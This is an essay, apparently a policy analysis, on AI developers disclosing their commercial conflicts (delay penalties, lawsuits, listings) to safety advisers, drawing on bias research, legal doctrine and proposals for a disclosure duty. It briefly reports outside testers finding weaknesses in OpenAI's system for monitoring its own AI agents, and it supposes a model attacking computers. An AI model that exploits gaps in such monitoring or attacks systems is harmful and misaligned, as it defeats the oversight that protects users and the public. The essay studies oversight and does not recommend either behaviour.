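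A recent experiment, reported in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, produced a weaker result. Otzipka and Volbert (2026) gave 159 German psychologists and psychology students a summary of a child abuse case and asked how credible the allegation was. Each participant first read a letter and a summary of a phone call setting out what one party expected, either the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court. Credibility ratings did not differ significantly between the groups. But when participants listed the evidence that had convinced them most, those working for the defence chose more points against the allegation than those working for the alleged victim.

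A safety adviser might likewise reach the same conclusion she would have reached anyway but fill her report with the tests the company prefers. That would matter to anyone who relied on her reasons as well as her conclusion. But the effect was small and barely statistically significant, and more than half of the participants were students. Otzipka and Volbert also note that two earlier teams used identical case materials and hiring letters, but only one produced the bias.

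The study also tested a way to prevent this bias. Half of the participants had to list the evidence in a grid, mark which explanations each item fitted, and favour the explanation with the least evidence against it. This made no significant difference. Under OpenAI's rule that directors must ignore stockholders' financial interests, directors have to correct for bias with much less help than these participants had.

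### Honest managers can be biased too

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, studied both advisers and the people who employ them. They began with 139 professional auditors from one of the big American accounting firms, who each read five difficult accounting cases. Some imagined that the company had hired them, and others that they were working for an outside investor. Those who imagined being hired by the company approved its accounting 29 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for the others.

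These auditors had unusually good reasons to be careful. They had all come from Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after its conviction over the Enron affair, and they had signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias". However, the difference in the values they put on the disputed items was not statistically significant.

For the second experiment, the researchers recruited 112 members of the public and put them in groups of four. One person in each group was selling a company, another was buying it, and each had an agent. After advising their clients, the agents privately told the researchers what they really thought the company was worth. They earned a bonus if they came within $3 million of the $14 million figure set by a panel of professors. The sellers' agents said $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents $9.8 million.

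The agents gained nothing by slanting these private answers, so they seem to have believed what they said. They knew their role might have influenced them but badly underestimated how much. The buyers' agents thought it had lowered their valuations by about $130,000, but the valuations were $4.2 million too low.

In a third experiment, the buyers and sellers also gave private valuations, and the researchers again paid for accuracy. The sellers said $18.4 million and the buyers $11.0 million. Both groups had the company-side conflict because they had a deal to win, and they couldn't put it aside even when they were paid to be accurate.

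This may be the most useful finding for safety advisers. A manager who has spent a year on a model can sincerely tell a council that the model is safe and still be wrong in the company's favor. Asking whether he is sure won't help, because he believes what he is saying. The council can't tell from his manner what his job is or what depends on the answer, and it needs to know both to decide what to check for itself.

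Moore and colleagues also varied how they paid the agents in the second experiment. Some received a fixed fee, some earned more if their client got a good price, and some could hope for future business from the client. The payment method did not significantly change the agents' private valuations. If the same is true at AI companies, a board may learn more from knowing that the head of sales wrote a briefing than from knowing the exact size of the contract. But 56 agents are too few to rule out a modest effect, and the sums were only a few dollars, so the experiment doesn't show whether $200 million would have more influence than $9.

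The researchers acknowledge that some participants may simply have wanted their private answers to match what they had already said publicly. The participants also didn't risk a lawsuit or a ruined reputation. Those risks might make a real manager more careful, although they are usually more distant than a launch date.

### Fingerprints and the Madrid bombing

Even experts who don't work for either side can change their minds when they learn something irrelevant. After the 2004 Madrid train bombings, the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the investigation to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, used this well-known mistake to test five fingerprint examiners with an average of 17 years' experience.

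For each examiner, the researchers secretly obtained a pair of prints that the examiner had judged to be a match about five years earlier. A colleague then gave the examiner the same pair and said it was the one the FBI had got wrong. The examiners had agreed months before to be tested at some point, but they didn't know this was the test. They had instructions to ignore the background and look only at the prints.

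Four of the five changed their decision. Three now said the prints definitely did not match, and one said there wasn't enough information to tell. Two other experts who knew nothing about the study had confirmed that all five pairs matched.

This result is striking, but the researchers didn't show another group of examiners their old prints without the story, so it isn't certain how many would have changed their minds anyway. Examiners sometimes contradict themselves when they see the same prints again (Kassin, Dror and Kukucka, 2013). Such inconsistency seems unlikely to explain four out of five changing their minds, but a sample of five is too small to rule it out.

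The examiners heard what the answer was supposed to be. They had no stake in it, and nobody told them about anyone else's. The closest equivalent for an AI evaluator would be hearing that a respected laboratory had already cleared the model. A late-delivery penalty is a much weaker hint, because it shows what the company wants, not what is true. Still, most of the examiners apparently couldn't disregard what they had heard, despite clear instructions to do so.

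### When people admit their motives

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested what happens when people reveal a stake to someone who relies on them, which none of the experiments above did. One participant had to estimate the value of a jar of coins with the help of a figure from another participant, who in some cases would earn more if the estimate was too high.

Cain and colleagues use "adviser" for the person who supplies the figure, who corresponds to the manager who briefs the council at an AI company. The outside safety adviser corresponds to the person making the estimate. The experiment is therefore the most direct test of telling people about a company-side conflict, and its results are discouraging.

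People who learned about the adviser's conflict did not discount his figure enough. Disclosure could also make the figure worse. An adviser who expects others to discount what he says may inflate it in advance, and may feel entitled to do so because they have been warned. In his dissertation, Cain compared disclosure to telling an audience to cover its ears while encouraging the speaker to "yell even louder".

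He also suggested that people often feel obliged to serve another person's interests once everyone knows what they are. If a product manager she likes tells a council member that a delay would cost OpenAI $200 million, she may feel that recommending the delay would be unkind. This is different from failing to discount what he tells her, and it could happen even if she had checked all his evidence.

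It is hard to know how well these findings apply outside the laboratory. The people with the jar couldn't ask for its contents to be recounted, but a safety adviser who learns about a penalty can ask for the original test results, which is more useful than discounting a manager's optimism by an arbitrary amount. In a passage that Decision Science News quotes, the researchers describe their experiment as "stylized" and deny that disclosure always hurts the people it is meant to help. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports their later experiments on when disclosure backfires.

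Other experiments have had better results. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, note that some experiments suggest real-world factors, such as feedback and the threat of sanctions, can reduce the harm. But they argue that disclosure tends to work best in laboratories that make it unrealistically obvious that the other person is lying on purpose. A product manager at OpenAI probably isn't lying, and if the council members can see that he is sincere, they may decide the penalty hasn't affected him. The buyers' and sellers' private valuations are a reason to avoid that mistake.

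Evidence from medicine is also mixed, though it concerns advisers' own conflicts, in this case payments to doctors. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* cites research in which a Massachusetts disclosure law reduced prescriptions of several types of drug. But after a later federal law, drug companies paid about as much on average as before and concentrated the money on fewer doctors.

A company could avoid some of these problems by changing who makes the disclosure. If its lawyers send the council the contract, the product manager may feel less entitled to exaggerate than if he had disclosed the conflict himself. But this is a guess, and he would still know that the council had the contract.

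### Judging the evidence first

*Sequential disclosure* is meant to make advisers suspicious of the company without letting its finances influence their first reading of the evidence. Advisers record a judgment on the safety evidence before they see the company's exposures. They can then ask for more evidence or change their minds, and if they change their minds, they write down why.

The idea comes from forensic science. In 2008 the biologist Dan Krane and a group of scientists and lawyers proposed a procedure for DNA evidence called sequential unmasking. Crime scene samples are often degraded or contain several people's DNA, and an analyst who has already seen the suspect's profile may read it into an ambiguous sample. The group therefore wanted analysts to interpret the sample before seeing the profile. In 2015 Dror, Krane and others extended the approach to fingerprints and other comparisons.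 They allowed examiners to revise their first analysis after seeing the suspect's print, but only within limits and with a record of the changes.

The Madrid error showed why the order of examination matters. The Justice Department's inspector general found that FBI examiners had worked backwards from Mayfield's print and persuaded themselves that they saw its features in the blurred one. An examiner who had to mark the blurred print's features before seeing Mayfield's would have found it harder to make that mistake.

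The evidence for sequential disclosure is mostly indirect. Experiments like the one by Dror and colleagues suggest that irrelevant information can alter an expert's judgment, which is a reason to delay it. They do not show that the delay improves her final decision, because she might record a sound judgment and then abandon it when she receives the information.

In the auditors' experiment, Moore and colleagues had half of the auditors work out their own figure before seeing the company's accounting, while the others saw the company's version first. The order made no significant difference, and it didn't reduce the effect of working for the company. But the auditors knew from the start who had supposedly hired them. A safety adviser also knows who appointed her, and she can read in a newspaper that Anthropic has promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing. Sequential disclosure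 can delay only information she doesn't already have, such as a delivery date in a bank's contract.

The method also needs some adapting, because a company's stakes can affect the evidence itself, whereas a suspect's confession doesn't change the ridges in a fingerprint. A deadline may be the reason that an evaluator got only five days for testing, or that three results are missing. If an adviser makes her first judgment without knowing that anything is missing, she is in the same position as the board that reads silence as 5.

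Before she makes her first judgment, she should therefore see a full list of the tests that managers planned, ran and dropped. She should learn about the money afterwards. That would put her a little closer to the position of a data monitoring committee, which sees the patients' results directly. Before anyone had mentioned a contract, she could ask why testing stopped after five days.

Suppose a board member records her recommendation for a two-week delay because a test of the model's hacking ability is unfinished, and then learns that the delay would cost $200 million. If she drops the recommendation without new evidence, her colleagues can see the change and ask why she made it. They can also see if she had approved the model and now demands a delay merely because the contract looks suspicious. It would be better for her to ask for the raw results of the tests that finished just before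 the deadline, and revise her judgment if they differ from the summary. The record gives other people a chance to notice any bias, though it doesn't remove it.

Recording a judgment can make it harder to revise, because people tend to defend positions they have already taken. Moore and colleagues cite research showing that people often bring their private beliefs into line with what they have said in public. An adviser who has announced that a model is safe may be reluctant to reconsider when she learns how badly the company wanted her to say so. It would probably help to keep the first judgment confidential and label it provisional. Advisers also need enough time between the two stages to get new evidence, which they won't have if the contract arrives an hour before the vote.

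No known experiment has tested this on AI safety advisers. Researchers could borrow Murrie and colleagues' design and give three groups of experts the same file on a model, with a few test results missing. One group would never learn about the company's stakes, one would learn about them at the start, and one would learn about them after recording a first judgment. The researchers could compare the groups' verdicts and count how many people asked for the missing results. They would do better to tell everyone that the company was invented. After his team deceived forensic experts, Boccaccini told Pacific Standard that those experts would probably never believe the team again, and AI safety has far fewer experts.

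## What legal and practical harm could disclosure do?

A company's lawyers may refuse to show an adviser its contracts even if they agree that reading them would help her judge a model better. They have to consider the people suing the company, the investors trading its shares and the customers it has promised not to discuss. The harm from disclosure depends mostly on which documents she wants to see.

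### When sharing legal advice exposes it

American law lets a company withhold confidential discussions with its lawyers from its opponents in court, a protection called attorney-client privilege. The company can lose this protection by showing the advice to an outsider. Suppose OpenAI's lawyers write a memo estimating that the Tumbler Ridge suits could cost it $500 million. If OpenAI gives the memo to its well-being council, the families' lawyers can argue that it is no longer confidential and demand a copy. If they got it, they would know how much to ask for in a settlement. Lawyers write guarded letters to auditors for the same reason.

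Attorney-client privilege normally covers a company's employees but not its consultants. However, some courts make an exception for outsiders who are the "functional equivalent" of employees, as McGuireWoods' *How Does the Privilege Apply to Independent Contractors* explains. The exception grew out of a dispute over Minnesota farmland that the Bieter Company wanted to develop. Bieter hired a consultant, Dennis Klohs, to find retail tenants. He worked from Bieter's office every day, dealt with city officials and sometimes met Bieter's lawyers alone. Bieter later sued rival developers, claiming they had bribed the mayor and city council members. The rivals demanded documents that Bieter's lawyers had shared with Klohs, and a lower court ordered Bieter to hand them over because he was neither its employee nor the lawyers' client.

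The Eighth Circuit reversed that order in *In re Bieter Company* (1994) because Klohs did an employee's work and knew things the lawyers needed to know. The court applied a five-part test. Among other things, the outsider must communicate with the lawyers at a superior's direction and so that the company can get legal advice, and the company must share the information only with people who need it.

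A safety council would probably fail this test. Its members meet occasionally and give the company their own opinions, whereas Klohs helped lawyers understand the facts. McGuireWoods' *Attorney-Client Privilege/Work Product Case Summary Database* includes a 2018 decision from northern California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based. The court held that the privilege doesn't cover an outsider whom a company enlists "merely to give his or her own advice about the client's situation", which is roughly what a safety adviser does. An adviser who took orders from a manager would be more likely to pass, but would no longer be very independent.

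A confidentiality agreement usually doesn't preserve privilege over material a company shares with outsiders. In *Diversified Industries, Inc. v. Meredith* (1977), the full Eighth Circuit held that a company that had given material to the SEC could still assert privilege against others, including a litigant seeking a report by its law firm. But most other federal appeals courts have rejected that reasoning, so a company in California can't count on it.

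The rules also vary by state, and state law governs most injury claims. According to Porter Wright (2011), at least seven states, including Illinois, still used a narrower test that protects lawyers' communications only with the people who control a company's decisions. Under that test, even many employees' communications with the company's lawyers are unprotected.

The objection is much weaker when the advisers are directors, because a company's lawyers can generally brief its board without losing the privilege. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is harder to classify, because it belongs to the Foundation and not to the company the families are suing. Documents that lawyers prepare for a lawsuit have a separate protection, called work product, which a company generally keeps unless it makes the documents much easier for an opponent to get. The $500 million memo might therefore stay protected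 even after the council had read it, but few lawyers would want to take that risk.

An adviser can usually do without the memo, because the privilege protects what a company and its lawyers tell each other but not the underlying facts. For example, OpenAI could tell her how many dangerous accounts its staff had flagged and how many it had reported to the police. Those numbers were never privileged, so sharing them wouldn't give up any privilege. She can also read the families' complaints, which are public. If she wants to know how much money is at stake, OpenAI could show her its insurance policy, which a defendant in federal court normally has to give the people suing it anyway. She would know less than OpenAI's lawyers about who is likely to win, but she doesn't need to predict the verdict to do her job.

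### What plaintiffs could do with advisers' papers

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents and sworn testimony, even from people who aren't part of the case. The rival developers in the farmland dispute wanted both. A family suing OpenAI could likewise demand a council member's notes and ask her what she had told the company.

The family's lawyers would mainly look for proof that OpenAI knew about a danger. Suppose the minutes of a council meeting record a warning that minors will get into adult mode, followed by a forecast of what the feature will earn. If OpenAI launches it anyway and a child is harmed, the family can show the jury that managers had both the warning and the forecast at the same meeting, and the jury may conclude that they ignored the warning for the money.

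Settlements can be very large. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who had raised the issue at its annual meetings, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. A lawyer who has read about that settlement will want as few damaging documents as possible.

However, most of the legal danger comes from the warning, which the council would give whether or not it had seen the forecast. OpenAI also has the forecast in its own files, and the family's lawyers can request it directly. Musk's lawyers obtained a lot of embarrassing evidence about OpenAI without an advisory council's help. Disclosure would add minutes that record the forecast alongside the warning. That could matter to a jury, but it adds much less legal risk than the objection suggests. If the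 company had followed the advice, the same minutes would help its defence.

A company could try to keep advisers' work secret by having its lawyers hire them. Attorney-client privilege can cover an expert who helps a lawyer understand what the client is saying, as an accountant might. But the privilege would belong to the company, so its managers could decide whether anyone outside learned of an adviser's warning. This would lower the company's risk from lawsuits, but it would also make the advisers much less useful to the public.

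### Inside information and Anthropic's listing

Anthropic's advisers may also learn things that would move its share price. If a trustee hears that the company will delay its next model by six months, she could profit by betting against the shares before the announcement.

Insider trading law already applied to Anthropic's shares when the company was private, but according to its prospectus, they had no public market. Since November 19, anyone with a brokerage account has been able to trade them. They opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17 that day (WGCU, *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO*, 2026), so the price can move a long way even without news about a model. According to The Tech Portal, most people who held shares before the listing can't sell all of them for up to 180 days, and the founders and other large holders must wait up to 365 days. These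 limits don't apply to an adviser who buys her first shares on the open market.

Anthropic also has to follow Regulation FD, which restricts what a listed company may tell selected people in private. The SEC's *Selective Disclosure and Insider Trading* (2000) explained that companies had been giving some analysts and large investors early warning of their earnings, which let them trade before everyone else. If a company deliberately gives such people important information that isn't public, it must publish that information at the same time. If it does so by accident, it must publish the information within 24 hours or by the start of the next trading day in New York, whichever is later.

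Most safety advisers fall outside Regulation FD, the SEC's rule on selective disclosure, though a lawyer might cite it as a reason to tell them nothing. The SEC first proposed to cover disclosures to anyone outside the company, then narrowed the rule after companies complained that they couldn't talk to suppliers or regulators. It now covers disclosures to professionals in the securities markets, such as brokers and fund managers, and to shareholders who seem likely to trade on the information. A professor with no shares is normally in neither group. If an adviser is in one of them, a delayed model or a customer's right to cancel might well fall under the rule, because the SEC's list of information that could be important to investors includes new products and the gain or loss of a contract.

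Even an adviser who owns shares can receive the information if she expressly agrees to keep it confidential. The SEC staff guidance *General Rule Regarding Selective Disclosure* (2009) confirms that she doesn't also have to promise not to trade. Insider trading law still applies to her, though, and a confidentiality agreement can make trading on the information illegal. The law generally treats her as trading on information if she is aware of it when she trades, so even selling shares to pay her daughter's tuition could expose her to liability.

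The simplest solution is for advisers, like Anthropic's trustees, to own no shares in the company. An exception for broad index funds would be sensible, because advisers may soon own Anthropic shares through their pensions without choosing to. One analytics firm expects index funds to have bought up to 30 percent of the shares on offer by the end of 2026, according to *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026). Regulation FD is therefore a weak reason for secrecy, since a signed confidentiality agreement removes most of the problem.

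The listing made some disclosure easier, because an adviser can read the public prospectus without signing an agreement or worrying about privilege. But the prospectus describes risks in general terms. For example, NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reported that Anthropic warns investors its public-benefit purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities. The prospectus also can't include contracts Anthropic signs later, and subsequent filings may mention them only if they matter to investors.

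### Promises to customers and suppliers

An AI developer often can't share a contract freely because it has promised the other party to keep information secret. Anthropic's standard terms, for example, apply confidentiality rules to anything that a party would reasonably understand to be confidential. The recipient may use such information only to exercise its rights and meet its obligations under the terms.

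Suppose a bank tells Anthropic that it needs a new model by March for a product launch. The launch plan is plainly the bank's secret, and Anthropic would find it hard to argue that telling a safety adviser about the plan helps carry out the contract. The size of Anthropic's penalty for late delivery is less clearly the bank's secret, though large customers often negotiate contracts that make all the terms confidential.

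The bank would probably struggle to prove it had lost money because one trustee had read its contract. But it might take its business elsewhere, or refuse to tell Anthropic about its plans next time. A leak would be worse, and every new recipient makes one more likely. METR reported in August 2026 that it had had two notable security incidents that year. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, they probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believed the attackers had reached no sensitive information, but a council of professors who keep documents on their own laptops would be easier to attack.

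This is a good reason to withhold the bank's contract, but not to withhold the conflict. Anthropic could tell the adviser that it would owe a customer between $150 million and $250 million if the model is delayed past March, without naming the bank or describing its product. She needs the deadline and the approximate size of the penalty, and neither would be much use to the bank's competitors. A range from $1 million to $1 billion would be almost useless to her and would protect the bank no better.

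The manager who writes a summary can leave out an awkward term, such as the bank's right to cancel, so somebody who isn't responsible for the launch would need to compare the summary with the contract. Suppliers are also harder to disguise, since only a few companies can rent out computing on the scale Anthropic needs. But the main terms of several of those deals are already public, so Anthropic has less to protect. For new contracts, it could ask the other party to agree in advance that safety advisers may see the terms.

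### Managers who stop talking

Disclosure could also make managers more careful about what they tell the board. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) models a board that both advises and monitors the chief executive. If he tells the directors more, they give him better advice but can also monitor him more closely. An independent board monitors him more strictly, so he may tell it less.

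This can make a friendly board more effective, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose good advice is worth 10 points to the chief executive, and he loses 30 points if the board overrules him. Any board that doesn't know the facts overrules him 10 percent of the time. If he shares the facts, a friendly board overrules him 30 percent of the time and a tough one 60 percent.

If the chief executive tells the friendly board what he is doing, his risk of being overruled rises by 20 percentage points, and he loses 6 points on average. The board's advice is worth more than that to him, so he tells them. Telling the tough board would raise the risk by 50 percentage points and he would lose 15 points on average, so he says nothing. Because the tough board doesn't know what he is doing, it overrules him only 10 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for the friendly board. Adams and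 Ferreira conclude that in cases like this, shareholders can be better off with a board that is friendly to management.

A later paper, *Advising and Monitoring CEOs*, complicates this conclusion. It models a board whose directors may have private information. In that model, a powerful chief executive who chooses the directors may want more monitoring than the shareholders do, so managers do not always resist a tough board.

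The problem could affect OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can stop a release but also needs managers to speak frankly. Anthropic's trust has a similar double role, since Anthropic says its trustees select directors and also advise the company's leaders. Kolter testified that his committee met no pushback, which is mildly reassuring, but he would not have known about information that nobody mentioned.

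The model applies much less well to a council without power. Under the model, the chief executive would be willing to tell such a council everything, because it can't overrule him and he avoids the 30-point loss. In practice, he may still worry that its members will resign in protest or, like people familiar with OpenAI's council, talk to a newspaper. He may also have little use for its advice if he created the council mainly to reassure the public. Even a small risk will then keep him quiet, and making the council friendlier won't change that.

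In Adams and Ferreira's model, the chief executive chooses what to share. A duty to hand over contracts would remove that choice, so the model partly supports such a duty. But while a rule can easily require a contract because it exists on paper, no rule can make a product manager admit that his team is exhausted or that he has a bad feeling about a test. If he has to give the committee every penalty clause, he may become more guarded about these concerns, which could matter more than the clauses. Nobody appears to have measured this at an AI company. The loss of candor is probably smaller if the legal department supplies the contracts and managers can discuss the tests without having to defend the deal.

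### What advisers give up

Confidential information can burden the person who receives it. A council member who has read OpenAI's contracts is more likely to be called as a witness, and she may have to hire a lawyer and spend days preparing to testify. If she mentions a deadline to a friend who trades on it, she could face an insider trading investigation. OpenAI could agree to pay her legal costs, which would be fair but would also make her more dependent on the company.

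She also loses some of her freedom to speak. Before the briefing, she could write an article guessing that OpenAI had rushed its tests to please a customer. If the contract then confirmed her guess, the non-disclosure agreement she signed might prevent her from publishing it. Even if she relied only on public sources, OpenAI could suspect her of using what she had read. An SEC rule bars companies from using such agreements to stop people from reporting possible securities violations to the agency, but rushing a safety test isn't normally one.

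Losing one informed critic matters more when outsiders know little. Ellen Aprill, a professor emerita at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" because companies don't have to publish much. A company can also use an adviser's silence to its advantage. If it says its council saw all the relevant contracts before a release, the public may assume the members approved, and a member who objected may not be free to explain why.

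Access itself can become a reward. When the SEC wrote Regulation FD, it was concerned that companies were excluding analysts from calls and meetings for publishing negative views, and that other analysts would write more favourably to keep their access. A safety adviser who enjoys seeing OpenAI's plans before everyone else might soften her criticism for the same reason. She would have less reason to do so if she were entitled to the information for a fixed term that managers couldn't cut short.

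METR's experience suggests that confidential access doesn't have to stop an evaluator from publishing. METR's *Updates* (2026) lists a February post on how METR protects confidential information, along with several published reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. In October, METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents, in which one employee each from METR and Redwood Research found several new weaknesses.

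But METR has a much stronger position than an unpaid professor. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, and developers want its reviews because outsiders take them seriously. It can refuse a job if the confidentiality terms are too strict. A professor who joins a council will probably get the company's standard agreement, and she may not realise how much it covers until she wants to criticise the company. Some experts could reasonably turn down these briefings so they can keep speaking publicly.

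## What would a workable disclosure duty contain?

Many proposals describe how outsiders should oversee AI developers, but most concern how independent the outsiders are and how much of the technology they can see. They contain little about what a developer should tell its advisers about the company's finances, so anyone drafting such a duty has to borrow most of it from other fields.

### What existing proposals leave out

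In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) discuss a closely related problem, which is that an outside board has to rely on public information and whatever the company decides to share. The company may withhold or misrepresent facts, send them late, or hide important ones in long documents. They propose that members check one source against another and get to know a few trusted employees. They also note that commercial pressure can lead companies to cut corners on safety, and suggest that a board could advise on partnerships and fundraising. A board that did this would see some of the company's deals.

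Schuett and colleagues, however, discuss only the members' own conflicts of interest. They propose that members with a conflict be required to abstain from voting, and that the company preferably fund the board indirectly, as Meta does by paying into a trust years in advance. They don't propose that the company tell the board what it stands to gain from the board's advice. They do note that a board set up as a separate organisation can sign a contract with the company that makes the board's decisions binding and sets penalties for breach. The same contract could oblige the company to disclose its exposures. A board of employees would learn more about what goes on inside the company, but managers could disband it at any time.

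Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that every leading AI company admit embedded evaluators. They would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its models and how they are trained. He acknowledged that commercial incentives can make AI's risks worse, but his list of the evaluators' tasks didn't include examining those incentives. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public at the time, and every new capability could help justify a share sale, as Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* pointed out. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei made embedded evaluators one of five principles for legislation. He described the five as a minimum, so legislators could add a disclosure duty without contradicting him.

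Anthropic has begun sharing internal information with outside evaluators. In October 2026 it gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the access its own risk assessors have, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reported that Anthropic encourages staff to share information with the six as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks. The evaluators might therefore hear about a deadline in conversation, but they probably won't be sent sales contracts, since alignment staff rarely are. They also cannot see customer data or legally privileged material, and that restriction might cover customers' contracts.

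Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR promises to disclose in its reports any conflicts it hasn't removed. Both rules deal with advisers' conflicts, and a disclosure duty would add a matching promise from the developer.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies on 37 indicators. Its reviewers found that the reassuring public messages of leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI didn't match the companies' commercial conduct. The index recommends that OpenAI's leaders lose the power to override the Safety Advisory Group, the internal group that assesses a model's risks, and that Google DeepMind appoint an executive risk officer and accept an independent audit. Its key recommendations don't include having companies tell advisers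 about their commercial stakes. Yet if executives can no longer overrule a safety group, they have more reason to influence what it is told.

### Which questions and which exposures

A disclosure duty would work better if it applied to a list of decisions, which could include releasing, delaying, restricting or withdrawing a model, pausing a training run, cutting tests short and changing a safety policy. Attaching a disclosure to every question a developer asks its advisers would be simple, but they would get the same paperwork for a help page as for a launch and would soon stop reading it. Disclosing only on request would take less work, but advisers can't ask about contracts they have never heard of.

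A manager could get around the list by asking for an "informal view" or by describing a delay as a change to the marketing plan. The duty should therefore apply whenever the advice could affect when a product launches, who can use it or how the company tests it, whatever the manager calls the question. It should also apply when a council raises a danger on its own initiative, or managers could avoid disclosure by not asking. The council's chair is a safer choice than the product manager for settling borderline cases, because if she is too demanding, the company spends an afternoon writing an unnecessary page.

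Deciding which exposures count is harder. A fixed threshold of $1 million would be easy to check, but advisers to a company as large as Anthropic would drown in contracts. A threshold of 1 percent of Anthropic's quarterly revenue would be about $170 million, which would leave out almost any executive's bonus. Asking what a reasonable adviser would want to know avoids both problems, but it lets a manager who wants to omit something call it immaterial. A short list of exposures that always count would limit his discretion:

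- payments, penalties and cancellation rights that depend on the decision
- pay or outside investments through which the people deciding, briefing the advisers or choosing the tests would gain or lose
- lawsuits and investigations over the same hazard
- financing terms that change if the company misses a revenue or product target

The list should include exposures that give the company a reason to be cautious, such as a lawsuit that a safer design might prevent. Otherwise every disclosure would suggest that the company wanted to go faster, and advisers would misread cases where it had a reason to slow down. The list should also include preliminary deals, such as OpenAI's agreement with Helion.

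### How much detail

The least a company could disclose is that it has a commercial interest in the launch. This protects every secret but gives an adviser no information she hadn't guessed, much like the single sentence about money in Jesse Gelsinger's consent form. Disclosing the whole contract gives her all the terms, but it may breach the customer's confidence and take her a weekend to read. A summary with dates and approximate amounts is usually enough, provided it shows how the cost of a delay changes with its length. A single total can hide a grace period or a date after which the customer can cancel.

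Summaries can be wrong even when nobody means to mislead. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it found that the company's summary of a staff survey had counted a missing answer as a negative one. Advisers therefore need a way to check the summaries they receive. For a 2025 review, Anthropic gave METR existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. Advisers could settle most doubts about a contract with a written answer or a half-hour interview with the person who negotiated it.

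### When to disclose, and who signs

Advisers could receive the conflict disclosure with the safety evidence, after recording a first judgment, or after giving their final advice. Disclosure after the final advice comes too late to prompt a question. Sending everything together is quickest, but knowing about the financial ties may affect how advisers interpret the test results. Disclosing the conflicts after a first judgment reduces that risk but requires a second meeting, and the research supports this approach only indirectly. Advisers should still get the full list of planned, completed and dropped tests at the start.

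The two-stage procedure won't suit every case. If a model is attacking somebody's computers, the council should advise at once and get the disclosure within a few days. Directors who have already read the company's financial reports can't forget them, but they can still write down what they think of the evidence before seeing a new contract.

Someone should certify the disclosure. A chief executive has the authority to make every department answer, but he may have the largest financial stake and know the least about the details. A product manager knows the launch date better than anyone but may lose his bonus if it slips. The general counsel, the company's chief lawyer, is probably the best choice if her pay doesn't depend on the decision, although lawyers tend to disclose as little as they can.

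The certificate should name the departments its signatory asked, because the people running a launch may not know what the sales team has promised. Boeing's programme managers said they didn't. Asking sales, finance and human resources the same few questions would take perhaps a day for an ordinary launch, but longer the first time, because most companies probably don't keep a list of contracts that penalise delay.

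### Keeping the disclosure current

A contract signed the day after a disclosure can make the disclosure misleading, so a workable duty would require the company to update advisers within two working days of any change that might have led one of them to ask a different question. Quarterly updates would be too slow for a launch in three weeks, and reporting every change would give advisers many trivial corrections. The duty would last until the company had acted on the advice and met any conditions attached to it, such as a year of monitoring.

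METR has a good method for showing what an update changed. It published two versions of its review of the February 2026 risk report, one covering the report as METR first received it and the other covering revisions it expected Anthropic to make. Both versions included an appendix explaining the differences, and METR promised a further version if the final text materially affected its opinions. If a council updated its advice this way, readers could see what it had believed before the company supplied the missing fact.

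### Omissions and refusals

If an omission has no consequences, busy managers will give disclosure low priority. Before a launch, it is reasonable for a committee's approval to lapse automatically when it discovers that the company left something out. After a launch, the same rule could force the company to withdraw a product used by millions of people because a lawyer forgot to disclose a clause that wouldn't have changed the committee's decision. Once a product is in use, it would be more sensible to require a new review within a fixed time and let the committee restrict the product in the meantime if the evidence justifies it.

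A contract could also set a financial penalty for omissions, similar to the one Schuett and colleagues suggest for breaches of a board's binding decisions. The company shouldn't pay it to the advisers, because they would then profit from finding omissions. A penalty small enough for a company to accept in advance probably won't deter it when a large contract is at stake, so advisers also need a remedy they can use themselves.

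A board could say publicly that it had asked about contracts affecting a launch date and that the company had declined to answer. Evaluators have already tested a version of this right. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. NDTV reported that METR can publicly question these redactions without revealing what they cover. METR has also proposed that developers be open about limits on access. After its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, METR's Lucas Sato listed the kinds of material it had redacted and said that none of the redactions had affected its conclusions.

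Even this statement might reveal that a secret contract exists, and a listed company's shares could fall on the news. It would be less dramatic if every recommendation carried a standard line saying whether the council had received complete, partial or no disclosure, and whether any gap affected its advice. Companies would still dislike this, and some might appoint more agreeable advisers. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, although Anthropic became more open during the talks.

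Reporting a company's refusal to answer a question should not require that company's approval. Evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need permission to publish. If that rule covered statements about missing information, Anthropic could refuse to answer a question and then stop the evaluator from reporting the refusal. Companies will sometimes accept less control. METR's agreements for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* did not give the participating companies the right to approve the industry-wide publication.

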